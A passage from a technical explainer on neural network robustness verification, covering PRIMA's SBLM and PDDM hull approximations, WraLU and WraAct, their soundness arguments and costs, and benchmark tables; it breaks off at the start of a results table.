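PDDM, the approximate algorithm, is more precise in fewer dimensions. Müller and colleagues prove that it is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions, and they report that it loses precision only slowly above that. The proof covers both pyramids in the example, but it covers none of the seven hulls for one of PRIMA's usual groups of three, because even the first hulls there have four dimensions (three inputs and one output). For these groups, the advantage of SBLM is that most hulls have four or five dimensions instead of six.

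The early hulls are also smaller because each covers only part of P. The eight pieces of the cube from earlier have 27 different corners. SBLM's first hulls involve 12 corners each, in four dimensions, the next two involve 18 each, in five dimensions, and only the last involves all 27.

When Müller and colleagues used SBLM with exact hulls on a small MNIST network, the running time fell by only about 20%. Most of PRIMA's speed-up came from adding PDDM.

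### The order of the outputs

With exact hulls, the order of the outputs does not affect the final polytope, but it changes the intermediate ones. If we reverse the order in the example, SBLM cuts at x₂ = 0 first and adds y₁ first. The hull of the upper half then has six corners and five inequalities, and the hull of the lower half has four corners and four inequalities. In the original order, the hull of each half has five corners and five inequalities.

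The order can also change the result when the hulls are approximate. Every inequality that involves the last output comes from the last hull, which has the most dimensions. In the original order, SBLM finds y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75 in three dimensions, where PDDM is guaranteed to be exact, but in the reverse order it has to find the same inequality in four. Müller and colleagues choose the order at random and do not vary it in their study of PRIMA's parameters, so it is unclear how much precision a better order could gain.

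### Sigmoid, Tanh and MaxPool

SBLM can handle any activation function whose inputs can be divided into regions with linear lower and upper bounds on the output in each. For Sigmoid and Tanh, which are smooth S-shaped curves, PRIMA cuts each input range at one point, chosen to minimise the area between the bounds. The bounds do not meet, so the pieces contain outputs that the function never produces, and even an exact hull of the pieces is looser than the hull of the function. For example, take Sigmoid over [−2, 2] with a cut at 0. At x = 0 its value is 0.5, and the hull of its graph allows at most about 0.53, but PRIMA's bounds allow 0.67. The gap between the bounds also turns each corner into two whenever SBLM adds an output. Adding three outputs at once would multiply the corners of every piece by eight, whereas SBLM computes its first hulls from pieces with only twice as many. MaxPool,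 which returns the largest of d inputs, needs d regions, one for each input that could be the largest. The output equals that input throughout its region, so exact hulls would give an exact result, as they do for ReLU. But each cut produces d parts instead of two, and a group of three MaxPool neurons with four inputs each can have 64 pieces.

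## How PRIMA approximates the hull of two polytopes

For each group of three neurons, SBLM needs seven convex hulls, each of two polytopes. PRIMA approximates each hull with the Partial Double Description Method (PDDM), which returns a region that contains the hull and may be slightly larger. The hard part is finding the hull's inequalities, since pooling the corners of the two polytopes is easy.

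### Turning a hull into an intersection

An inequality holds on the hull of two polytopes P and Q exactly when it holds on both P and Q. PDDM therefore looks for inequalities that the two polytopes have in common, and duality turns this search into geometry. If the origin lies in the interior of P, the dual of P is

P* = { c : c·x ≤ 1 for every x in P },

where c·x means c₁x₁ + … + c_dx_d. Each point c of the dual stands for an inequality, c·x ≤ 1, that holds on all of P. The dual has these properties:

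- Each corner v of P gives an inequality of P*, namely v·c ≤ 1, because a linear inequality holds on P if it holds at every corner.
- Each inequality needed to describe P gives a corner of P*.
- The dual of the hull of P and Q is the intersection of P* and Q*.
- Enlarging a polytope shrinks its dual, and taking the dual twice gives back the original polytope.

Duality reverses inclusion, so a verifier can safely use only part of the intersection of P* and Q*. Each point it finds still gives a valid inequality for the hull, so the region these inequalities describe contains the hull. That region may be larger than the hull, which makes the analysis less precise but cannot cause a false proof.

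The pieces that SBLM produces do not have the origin in their interior, because they are flat (each new output is a linear function of the inputs) and the origin is often one of their corners. Müller and colleagues therefore write an inequality as b + a·x ≥ 0 and use the vector (b, a), up to positive scaling, as the dual point. This turns a d-dimensional polytope into a cone in d + 1 dimensions, and the properties above still hold.

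### Why the exact intersection takes so long

The double description method, which k-ReLU uses, would add the inequalities of Q* to P* one at a time. Each inequality can remove corners, and new corners arise between the removed corners and the remaining ones. If an inequality removes half the corners, the number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of corners, and the method then applies the next inequality to the longer list.

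Allamigeon, Id-Sahra and Strub (2026) explain in *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* that the intermediate polytopes can have exponentially more corners than the final one, and they list neural network verification among the applications where this conversion is a main bottleneck. In a fixed dimension, the upper bound theorem keeps the length of the lists polynomial, but the exponent is 3 for the six-dimensional hull of a triple and 4 for the eight-dimensional hull of a group of four.

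Another exact method, reverse search, avoids the intermediate polytopes by moving from corner to corner of the final polytope, as the simplex method for linear programs does. It still has to list every corner, and each corner becomes an inequality in the verifier's linear program. An approximate method can reduce both the computation and the number of inequalities.

### The steps of PDDM

PDDM works with a partial double description. In the dual, this is a complete list of inequalities together with a possibly incomplete list of points that satisfy them all. In terms of the original polytopes, PRIMA knows every corner but may be missing some of the inequalities. The method has six steps:

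1. Translate P and Q into their duals. This takes no real computation, because the lists of corners and inequalities just swap roles.
2. Add all the inequalities of Q* to P* at once, and sort the listed points of P*. Inside points satisfy every new inequality strictly, boundary points satisfy them all but at least one with equality, and outside points violate at least one. Keep the inside and boundary points.
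3. Shoot a ray from each inside point towards each outside point, and record where it first meets the boundary of a new inequality.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with P and Q exchanged, and merge the two lists.
5. Call an inequality active at a point if the point satisfies it with equality. Delete a point if all its active inequalities are also active at another listed point.
6. Translate the remaining points back into inequalities for the hull.

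A two-dimensional example shows why PDDM works in both directions. Let P be the diamond with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let Q be the kite with corners (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (−2, 0) and (0, −4). Their hull has corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −4), and PDDM has to find the hull's four sides.

The four inequalities of P are ±x₁ ± x₂ ≤ 1, so the corners of P* are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only (1, 1) is an inside point, since x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 holds strictly at every corner of Q, while the other three inequalities fail at (−2, 0) or (0, −4). PDDM shoots three rays from (1, 1):

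- The ray towards (1, −1) stops at (1, −0.25), because of the corner (0, −4) of Q.
- The ray towards (−1, 1) stops at (−0.5, 1), because of the corner (−2, 0).
- The ray towards (−1, −1) stops at (−0.25, −0.25), where it meets the condition for (0, −4) before the one for (−2, 0).

The last of these points is valid but is not a corner of the intersection. This direction misses the corner (−0.5, −0.25), which represents the side from (−2, 0) to (0, −4). If PDDM stopped here, the result would have an area of 10.8 instead of 7.5.

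In the other direction, PDDM starts from the inequalities of Q, which include the missing side. That inequality holds strictly on P, so it is now the only inside point. Its three rays give two points that PDDM already has and one new point, (8/9, 1). The merged list has six points.

| Point c | Inequality | Corners of P and Q where it is active | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | kept |
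| (1, −0.25) | x₁ − 0.25x₂ ≤ 1 | (1, 0), (0, −4) | kept |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (−2, 0), (0, 1) | kept |
| (−0.5, −0.25) | −0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ ≤ 1 | (−2, 0), (0, −4) | kept |
| (−0.25, −0.25) | −0.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ ≤ 1 | (0, −4) | deleted |
| (8/9, 1) | (8/9)x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | (0, 1) | deleted |

The four remaining inequalities are the sides of the hull. Neither direction finds all four by itself.

On ReLU pieces, ray shooting produces inequalities such as y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75 from the truncated diamond. On the upper piece, where y₂ = x₂, PDDM starts from 1.2 − x₂ ≥ 0, which holds strictly on the lower piece too. It moves towards x₂ − y₂ ≥ 0, which fails on the lower piece. The points on the way have the form

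1.2 − x₂ + t(x₂ − y₂) ≥ 0.

On the lower piece, y₂ = 0, and the tightest case is the corner with x₂ = −2, where the left side equals 3.2 − 2t. The ray therefore stops at t = 1.6, and dividing by 1.6 gives 0.75 + 0.375x₂ − y₂ ≥ 0.

### Deleting points cheaply

The deletion in step 5 keeps the lists short, which matters because the output of one hull is the input of the next. With a complete list, a verifier could keep only the true corners, identified by the number of independent inequalities active at each. An incomplete list may contain few true corners or none, so this rule could delete every point. A verifier could instead delete a point only if the region stays the same without it, but checking this requires solving a full convex hull problem.

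PDDM's rule, which Müller and colleagues call A-irredundancy, only compares rows of a table of zeros and ones that records which inequalities are active at each point. It may delete a duplicate of a true corner, but it never loses the corner itself. It can still lose precision. If PDDM has found two points in the middle of the same edge but neither end, both points have the same active inequalities, so the rule keeps only one of them and the known region loses the segment between them.

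### Why the result is sound

Each inequality that PDDM returns comes from step 2 or step 3. An inequality from step 2 is an inequality of one polytope that also holds on the other. An inequality from step 3 is a weighted average of two inequalities that hold on the first polytope, so it holds there. It also holds on the second polytope, because the ray starts at an inequality that holds there and stops at the last one that does. Every returned inequality therefore holds on both polytopes and on their hull. Deleting some of them can only enlarge the region they define, so it still contains the hull.

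The argument still works after several rounds of hulls. The pooled corners from one round describe the exact hull, even if PDDM has missed some of its inequalities, and the next round checks every new inequality against those corners. The missed inequalities can therefore make later constraints looser, but not invalid.

The lists of corners must be complete, however. If a corner is missing, PDDM may accept an inequality that excludes that corner and some true behaviour of the network. Corners can be missed when software enumerates them with rounded numbers. Ma and colleagues, whose hull method also starts from a list of corners, repeat the computation in exact fractions if the number of corners looks abnormal.

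A more rigorous safeguard is to certify the list. Allamigeon and colleagues wrote a checker in the proof assistant Rocq that can confirm that a list contains every corner of a polytope. Running the checker is typically 1.5 to 5 times faster than enumerating the corners with lrslib, a standard reverse search program. The checker's correctness proof is computer-checked, but it relies on results for which they have so far given only written proofs.

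### Exactness up to three dimensions

Müller and colleagues prove that PDDM gives the exact hull of polytopes with up to three dimensions if it starts from complete descriptions. The idea is to count where the active inequalities at a corner of the intersection come from. In three dimensions, a corner needs three independent active inequalities, which can divide between P* and Q* as follows:

- **All three from one dual.** The corner is already a corner of that dual, so it is on its list.
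- **Two from one dual and one from the other.** The two inequalities place the corner on an edge of the first dual, and the third cuts that edge. The edge joins two listed points, so a ray between them finds the corner.

In four dimensions, a corner needs four active inequalities, and two may come from each dual. Such a corner lies on no edge of either dual, so PDDM may miss it. The missed corner corresponds to a missing inequality that touches P along one edge and Q along another.

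The printed proof has a gap. It assumes that when a new inequality cuts an edge, the end that satisfies this inequality is an inside point. But that end may violate a different new inequality, and then PDDM shoots no ray from it. For example, let P be the diamond with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±1), and let Q have corners (±1, 0) and (0, ±2). The hull is |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, but every inequality of P fails somewhere on Q, and vice versa. There are therefore no inside or boundary points in either direction, and the printed algorithm returns no inequalities, which is sound but useless.

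The pieces of a ReLU cannot cross in this way, but they share the face where the neuron's input is 0, so many inequalities of one piece touch the other and count as boundary points. For the left half of the truncated diamond, the joint inequality x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2 lies on the ray from 2 + x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 towards x₂ − y₂ ≥ 0. The starting inequality is active at the shared corner (−2, 0, 0), so it is a boundary point. The printed algorithm shoots rays only from inside points and would miss the joint inequality, although the paper lists it in the result.

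Allowing rays to start at boundary points too fixes this, and PRIMA's implementation presumably does something equivalent. With that change, PDDM is exact for ReLU pieces in three dimensions. Take the upper piece, on which y₂ − x₂ = 0. On the lower piece, y₂ − x₂ is positive except on the shared face. If f ≥ 0 is any inequality of the upper piece, then

f + t(y₂ − x₂) ≥ 0

holds on both pieces once t is large enough, and the smallest such t gives the tightest version, which a ray will find. The same works with the pieces exchanged and y₂ in place of y₂ − x₂. Every face of a three-dimensional hull contains an edge of one of the two pieces, so these inequalities include all the faces.

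### The worst-case cost

For two polytopes with at most v corners and a inequalities each, Müller and colleagues prove that PDDM takes time

O(v·a⁴ + a² log a²).

Most of this running time comes from the deletion step. Ray shooting in each direction uses at most a²/4 rays, so the merged list has at most 2(a + a²/4) points. Comparing all pairs takes on the order of a⁴ comparisons, each of which checks up to v active inequalities. Sorting the points by their number of active inequalities adds the a² log a² term.

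The formula contains the fourth power of the number of inequalities, so doubling that number can multiply the running time by 16. The published paper says in one place that the time grows "quadratically", but the 2021 draft by Müller and colleagues gives the same formula and correctly calls the growth quartic.

The exponents do not depend on the dimension, whereas the exact algorithm's exponent is half the dimension. But the bound applies to a single hull computation, and a group of three ReLUs needs three rounds of these computations. If the deletion step removed nothing, 20 inequalities could become 240 after one round, 29,280 after two and more than 400 million after three. The counts for real groups are far lower.

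### Exact and approximate hulls compared

Müller and colleagues compared the approximate and exact hulls on 5×100, an MNIST network with layers of 100 neurons. They took the roughly 360 groups of three ReLUs that PRIMA processed for one image and computed each group's relaxation with SBLM and PDDM, with an exact hull, and with separate triangles.

| | SBLM and PDDM | Exact hull | Separate triangles |
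|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of inequalities per group | 44 | 156 | 9 |
| Average volume, relative to the exact hull | about 1.05 | 1 | about 4 |

The approximate hulls were about 200 times faster to compute. The extra 112 inequalities of an exact hull remove only about 5% of the volume. In six dimensions, volume grows by 5% if every length grows by 0.8%, and by a factor of 4 if every length grows by 26%. A linear program's bound depends on lengths, so the loss from PDDM is small compared with what the joint relaxation gains over triangles.

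PRIMA saves more time on larger groups. For a group of four ReLUs, it takes less than 50 milliseconds, while computing the exact hull takes several minutes. For a group of three Sigmoid or Tanh neurons, PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds, while a direct exact computation can take minutes.

Ma and colleagues ran an independent comparison on random input polytopes instead of polytopes from a network. The table gives their averages for groups of k neurons with 3ᵏ random inequalities on the inputs, about as many as PRIMA's octahedral constraints. Volumes are relative to the exact hull's volume.

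| Group size | Time, exact | Time, PRIMA | Inequalities, exact | Inequalities, PRIMA | Volume, PRIMA | Volume, triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 ms | 0.16 ms | 12.5 | 12.3 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.38 s | 1.1 ms | 394 | 53 | 4.1 | 15 |
| 4 | 596 s | 21 ms | 38,035 | 282 | about 6 | about 76 |

The volumes in the table combine the loss from PDDM with the loss from loosening the inputs. PRIMA's code accepts only octahedral constraints, so Ma and colleagues first enclosed each random polytope in a larger octahedral one, while the exact method used the original. The comparison on the MNIST network, where PRIMA's 5% looks much better, is a better measure of PDDM itself because both methods started from the same octahedral constraints.

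Faster exact algorithms would still produce the same lists of inequalities. At about 38,000 per group of four, a few hundred groups would add millions of rows to the linear program.

### Why looser hulls proved more properties

Müller and colleagues also ran the whole verifier on the first 100 MNIST test images with the 5×100 network. Some runs included bound refinement, which solves extra optimisation problems to tighten the input interval of each unstable neuron before the final proof attempt.

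| How PRIMA computes hulls | Bound refinement | Images proved robust | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, all outputs at once | no | 28 | 133.3 |
| Exact, one output at a time (SBLM) | no | 28 | 107.0 |
| SBLM and PDDM | no | 28 | 15.5 |
| Exact, all outputs at once | yes | 52 | 313.0 |
| SBLM and PDDM | yes | 55 | 99.8 |

Without refinement, SBLM and PDDM together made the verifier almost nine times faster and lost no proofs. PDDM alone accounts for a factor of about seven. With refinement, the version with looser hulls proved three more images than the exact version in about a third of the time. It was even faster than the exact version without refinement, and it proved almost twice as many images.

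Müller and colleagues attribute PRIMA's three extra proofs to fewer timeouts and the tighter intervals that result. Refinement solves many optimisation problems under a time limit, and the long lists of inequalities from exact hulls slow each one down. If the solver runs out of time, the neuron keeps a wider interval, which can loosen later bounds too. Müller and colleagues also describe PRIMA's constraints as more diverse, but the time limit is enough to explain the difference. With unlimited time, we would expect the exact hulls to verify at least as many images, because a looser relaxation can never give a better bound if everything else is equal.

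With exact hulls, computing the joint constraints takes up most of the verifier's running time on the 5×100 network. With SBLM and PDDM, the share falls to about half, and on ConvSmall, a larger convolutional network for CIFAR10, it is only 7%. An even faster hull algorithm would therefore save little time on ConvSmall unless it also produced fewer inequalities for the linear program.

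## WraLU and WraAct: hulls built from the function's own faces

PRIMA's hull step works on any two polytopes, so it makes little use of the ReLU's shape. WraLU, an alternative hull step by Ma and colleagues, starts from faces that every ReLU hull has. Because ReLU is convex, the inequalities yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ xᵢ define the hull's lower faces, which bound the outputs from below. WraLU includes these without any computation, so it only has to find the upper faces.

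### Tilting the input inequalities

With two inputs and one output, adding y₁ folds the input polygon along the line x₁ = 0. The part with x₁ ≤ 0 stays at y₁ = 0, and the other part rises along y₁ = x₁. A plane through an outer edge of this folded sheet can still rotate about that edge. WraLU fixes the plane's position by rotating it until it touches a corner of the part that doesn't contain the edge. In higher dimensions, a hyperplane replaces the plane, and a face one dimension lower than the hyperplane replaces the edge.

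In formulas, each inequality f(x) ≥ 0 of the input polytope P becomes

f(x) ≥ β₁y₁ + β₂(y₁ − x₁).

The last term vanishes where x₁ ≥ 0, and the term with β₁ vanishes where x₁ ≤ 0. WraLU makes both coefficients as large as the corners of P allow:

- β₁ is the smallest value of f/y₁ over the corners with x₁ > 0.
- β₂ is the smallest value of f/(y₁ − x₁) over the corners with x₁ < 0.

The whole construction has four steps:

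1. List the corners of P once and compute the ReLU outputs at each.
2. Take the next output yᵢ and compute the two coefficients for every inequality that came from P.
3. Replace each of these inequalities by its tilted version, and add yᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ ≥ xᵢ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the tilted inequalities until every output has had its turn.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the first output on the truncated diamond from the PRIMA paper, with corners (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2), (0.8, 1.2), (2, 0) and (0, −2). For the inequality 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the left side equals 4 at both corners with x₁ > 0. Dividing it by y₁ gives 2 at (2, 0) and 5 at (0.8, 1.2), so β₁ = 2. At (−2, 0) the left side is 0, so β₂ = 0. The table shows the results of both rounds for all five inequalities.

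| Inequality of P | After adding y₁ | After adding y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 + x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ ≥ 0 | 2 + x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ 0 |
| 2 + x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 + x₁ − x₂ − 2y₁ ≥ 0 | the same |
| 2 − x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 + x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ ≥ 0 | the same |
| 2 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2 + x₁ − x₂ − 2y₁ ≥ 0 | the same |
| 1.2 − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.2 − x₂ ≥ 0 | 1.2 + 0.6x₂ − 1.6y₂ ≥ 0 |

Dividing the last entry by 1.6 gives y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75. Together with the four lower faces, these are the six inequalities of the exact hull, which WraLU finds without cutting the diamond into pieces.

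### Why the corners of P are enough

Cutting P along the axes creates new corners, such as (0, 1.2). WraLU does not check its tilted inequalities at these corners, but Ma and colleagues prove that they still hold there. A short argument with concave functions gives the same result.

Suppose the current inequality F ≥ 0 holds for all true outputs. F is a linear function of the inputs minus non-negative multiples of yⱼ and yⱼ − xⱼ for the outputs added so far. Each of these terms is convex in the inputs, so F is concave in them. Where xᵢ ≥ 0, the tilted left side is F − β₁xᵢ, which is also concave. A concave function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner, and the part of P with xᵢ ≥ 0 has two kinds of corners:

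- Corners of P with xᵢ > 0, where F − β₁xᵢ ≥ 0 by the choice of β₁.
- Points with xᵢ = 0, where the expression equals F, which is at least 0.

The same argument with β₂ covers the part with xᵢ ≤ 0. Tilting therefore never excludes a true input-output pair. The new left side is again concave, so the argument also applies to the next output.

### A triangle where WraLU gains nothing

The proof depends on non-negative coefficients, but some hulls have faces that need a negative one. Ma and colleagues give the example of the input region

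x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ −1, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2,

with corners (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (3, −1). WraLU tilts the first two inequalities to y₁ ≤ 0.75(x₁ + 1) and y₂ ≤ 0.75(x₂ + 1), and leaves the third unchanged. These are just the upper sides of the separate triangle relaxations, so treating the neurons together has added nothing.

The exact hull has two more inequalities, one of which is

2 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ −y₁ + 3(y₂ − x₂).

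The other is its mirror image. At the input (0, 2), the exact hull allows y₂ = 2.25 only with y₁ = 0.75, while WraLU also allows it with y₁ = 0. Adding the outputs in reverse order gives the same result. PRIMA can find the displayed inequality because SBLM first cuts at x₁ = 0, and the inequality then defines a face of each half.

Like PDDM, WraLU is exact with two inputs and one output. In that case, an upper face touches at least three corners of the folded sheet, so at least two of them lie on the same lower face and form one of its edges, which WraLU can start from. In higher dimensions, an upper face can touch several lower faces without containing such an edge.

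### Cost and group size

For an input polytope in d dimensions with a inequalities and v corners, WraLU takes time

O(d²·a·v),

compared with a fourth power of a for a single PDDM hull. A group of three has 26 octahedral constraints and at most 48 corners, so the three rounds need at most 26 × 48 × 3 = 3,744 divisions. The formula leaves out the time for listing the corners of P, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. WraLU does this once per group, using cdd, the same library as k-ReLU.

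PRIMA's code accepts only octahedral constraints and groups of up to four neurons. WraLU accepts any bounded polytope, so it could also use relations such as the earlier bound on 2x₁ − x₂. Ma and colleagues ran WraLU with up to eight inputs and report that it finished within 10 seconds.

### Tests on random polytopes

The comparison on random input polytopes in the previous section also included WraLU and a variant, WraLUX, which runs the construction in one order and in its reverse, then intersects the results. The table shows averages, with volumes relative to the exact hull.

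| Group size | Volume, WraLU | Volume, WraLUX | Volume, PRIMA | Time, WraLU | Time, PRIMA | Inequalities, WraLU | Inequalities, PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.21 ms | 0.16 ms | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.36 ms | 1.1 ms | 39 | 53 |
| 4 | about 4 | about 2.5 | about 6 | 0.76 ms | 21 ms | 80 | 282 |

For groups of four neurons, WraLU was about 27 times faster than PRIMA's method and almost 800,000 times faster than the exact computation. It always returns one inequality for each inequality that describes P, plus two per neuron. In a second test, where P had more inequalities, WraLU returned 93 inequalities for groups of three, while PRIMA returned 52.

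(The paper gives the number of random inequalities as 3ᵏ, but WraLU's output counts fit k³, which is 8, 27 and 64 for the three group sizes. If the tests with eight inputs followed the same pattern, they used 512 random inequalities, or 4,096 in the denser version. A group of eight has 6,560 octahedral constraints.)

Since PRIMA's method started from looser inputs in this test, the volumes do not show that WraLU's hull step is tighter. WraLU and the exact method started from the same inputs, and for groups of three, WraLU's region had twice the volume of the exact hull. In six dimensions, that corresponds to lengths about 13% greater. Ma and colleagues do not report WraLU's volumes on groups from a real network, where PRIMA's hulls came within about 5% of the exact volume. The volume estimates for groups of four are rough because they come from the share of random points that fall inside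 the region, and only about two in a million fell inside the exact hull.

### WraLU inside PRIMA

Ma and colleagues made a fairer comparison by replacing only SBLM and PDDM in PRIMA with WraLU, keeping PRIMA's octahedral constraints and grouping rule. They tested ten standard MNIST and CIFAR10 networks on the first 100 correctly classified images for each. The table shows five of these networks, with groups of three, n_s = 20 and s = 1. Times are totals for all 100 images.

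| Network | LP constraints, PRIMA | LP constraints, WraLU | LP seconds, PRIMA | LP seconds, WraLU | Total seconds, PRIMA | Total seconds, WraLU | Proved, PRIMA | Proved, WraLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FCTiny | 342,000 | 195,000 | 20 | 10 | 112 | 70 | 56 | 58 |
| MNIST FCBig | 3.86 million | 2.12 million | 325 | 262 | 1,799 | 1,338 | 58 | 58 |
| CIFAR10 FCSmall | 345,000 | 221,000 | 83 | 50 | 579 | 434 | 65 | 64 |
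| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | 1.53 million | 1.30 million | 180 | 302 | 822 | 857 | 57 | 57 |
| CIFAR10 ConvBig | 6.93 million | 6.90 million | 1,846 | 1,881 | 11,030 | 9,865 | 51 | 51 |

On FCTiny, WraLU adds about 26 inequalities per group, one for each octahedral constraint, and PRIMA adds about 48, which is why the linear program shrinks by almost half on fully connected networks. With groups of four, WraLU adds 80 and PRIMA adds 195, and the largest cut in the linear program's constraints is 63%. On ConvBig, almost all the constraints come from the rest of the network, so WraLU hardly changes the total.

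Fewer constraints do not always make the linear program faster to solve. On CIFAR10 ConvSmall, the solver took 68% longer with 15% fewer constraints. On ConvBig, the total time fell by more than 1,100 seconds, although the hull step was only 26 seconds faster and solving the linear program took slightly longer, so some of the differences in total time may be variation between runs.

Numerical failures affected the results on one of the ten networks, MNIST ConvBig. On the other nine combined, PRIMA and WraLU each proved 517 images with groups of three, and WraLU took 12% less time. With groups of four and n_s = 100, WraLU proved 535 images and PRIMA 528, and WraLU took 16% less time.

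Ma and colleagues also trained twelve larger networks on four image datasets. With ReLUs in groups of three, WraLU proved robustness on 665 of 1,200 images and PRIMA on 640, and WraLU took 14% less time overall. PRIMA proved more than WraLU on only one network, 48 images to 44.

WraLU verified the most images on FCTiny with groups of five, which PRIMA cannot process, but groups of this size took far longer. The table gives WraLU's results with n_s = 100.

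| Group size | s | Number of groups | Images proved | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5,500 | 62 | 145 |
| 4 | 2 | 92,298 | 66 | 1,791 |
| 5 | 1 | 2,768 | 58 | 628 |
| 5 | 2 | 31,415 | 71 | 7,067 |
| 5 | 3 | 494,843 | 49 | 115,975 |

PRIMA verified at most 65 images on this network under any setting. With s = 1, groups of five did worse than groups of four, probably because there were only half as many groups. The drop to 49 in the last row probably comes from numerical failures or time limits, since the many additional groups should tighten the relaxation.

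### From ReLU to other activation functions

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (2025), by Ma, Wang and Bai, extends the construction to functions such as Sigmoid, Tanh and MaxPool. Their method, WraAct, bounds the activation function with double-linear-piece functions, which have two linear pieces, like ReLU, and then builds the hull's faces from them. Another method, *Support Triangle Machine* (2025), starts from an existing single-neuron approximation and lifts it to several neurons.

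Ma and colleagues had already sketched the idea for ELU, which equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. Over [−2, 2], ELU lies above the two lines y = x and y = −0.86, which serve as lower faces. It lies below the function

g(x) = max(0.43x, x),

which has the same bent shape as ReLU. Tilting works for g if y − 0.43x takes the place of y. The resulting inequalities also hold for ELU, because they only limit the outputs from above and ELU never exceeds g.

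For two ELU neurons over the full diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2, tilting 2 + x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 twice gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.57 + 0.72(x₁ + x₂).

The best separate upper bounds add up to 1.14 + 0.72(x₁ + x₂). The joint constraint halves the constant term, as it did for two ReLUs over the same diamond.

WraAct was on average 400 times faster and 150 times more precise than SBLM and PDDM on Sigmoid, Tanh and MaxPool, and it produced half as many constraints. It handled up to eight inputs within 10 seconds. If precision was measured by volume, as in the WraLU tests, being 150 times more precise in six dimensions corresponds to lengths 2.3 times shorter. PRIMA can lose more precision on smooth functions than on ReLU, because its bounds on each segment do not meet.

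Ma, Wang and Bai also put WraAct into a complete verification pipeline. It proved over 40 of 100 benchmark samples, compared with under 10 for single-neuron verification, and up to 20 more than PRIMA. On residual networks with 22,000 neurons, it finished each sample within a minute. The abstract does not break these counts down by network or activation function, so they do not establish a gain on ReLU networks.

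The improvement over single-neuron verification also depends on how the baseline is set up. In the WraLU tests, CROWN verified 3 of 100 images on MNIST FCTiny and DeepPoly verified 44, although the two methods are mathematically identical. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to default settings, such as DeepPoly's restriction of changed pixels to valid values between 0 and 1.

WraAct takes its treatment of ReLU from WraLU, which the project page *WraAct* describes as the version optimised for networks that use only ReLU. A newer page, *WraAct* by Ma, Wang and Bai (2025), reports the 400-fold speed-up for Sigmoid, Tanh, MaxPool and related cases. PRIMA's hulls were already close to exact on the ReLU groups from the MNIST network, so a 150-fold gain in volume would be impossible there.

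## Solving the linear program and finding out why a proof fails

Adding every group's inequalities completes the linear program. For 5×100, the MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the program has 1,794 variables: 784 pixels, an input and an output for each of the 500 hidden neurons, and ten scores.

### From an optimum to a verdict

As before, the network is robust on the box if the minimum of the margin f_t − f_j is positive for each of the nine wrong classes. If a minimum is zero or negative, the verifier can run the real network on the point where the solver found it, since the pixel values there form an image inside the box. If the network misclassifies this image, it is a counterexample to the property. Otherwise the property remains undecided, because a counterexample may still lie elsewhere in the box.

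The earlier two-input network shows both possibilities. With triangles, the LP gives x₇ = y₁ + 2y₂ a maximum of 5, at the input a = 1, b = −1. The real network outputs x₇ = 4 on this input, which satisfies the property x₇ ≤ 4. If the property had been x₇ ≤ 3.5, the same input would have disproved it. The LP solution has y₁ = 1 while the network has y₁ = 0, and y₂ = 2 in both, so the whole error comes from the first ReLU.

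### PRIMA's cascade

Many images need only a fast method, so Müller and colleagues apply increasingly expensive ones in turn:

1. Try DeepPoly, or its GPU version GPUPoly on convolutional networks.
2. If that fails, add multi-neuron constraints for all activation layers and solve the LP.
3. If that fails too, tighten the input bounds of individual neurons, tighten the joint constraints, and encode the last layers exactly.

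The cascade stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when time runs out.

Like kPoly, PRIMA tightens a neuron's bounds by minimising and maximising its input over the relaxation of the earlier layers. The first layer doesn't need this, because its inputs are weighted sums of pixels that vary independently, so interval arithmetic gives their exact ranges. On fully connected networks, PRIMA uses a MILP for the second layer and LPs for later ones. Müller and colleagues found that using MILPs for more layers did not scale. On 5×100, up to 400 neurons lie beyond the first layer, so refinement involves up to 800 optimisation problems per image, compared with nine for the final verdict.

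The MILP gives each unstable ReLU a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, proves that the following constraints are then exact for an input x between l and u:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ uδ
- y ≤ x − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 0, the constraints force y = 0 and x ≤ 0. With δ = 1, they force y = x and x ≥ 0. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, they describe exactly the triangle. Over [−2, 2] at x = 0, for example, the upper bounds on y are 2δ and 2(1 − δ), so δ = 0.5 allows y = 1, while δ = 0 and δ = 1 both force y = 0. The solver gains precision over the triangle by trying both 0 and 1, but the work grows exponentially, as described earlier. On convolutional networks, PRIMA therefore encodes only some neurons in the last one or two layers, which are usually narrow.

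### Which step produces the proofs

Müller and colleagues tested the 5×100 network with and without these refinements, using the first 100 MNIST test images and ε = 0.026. The network classifies 99 of the images correctly. Counterexamples are known for nine of those, so no verifier could prove more than 90.

| Groups | Refined neuron bounds | Exactly encoded | Proved | Seconds per image |
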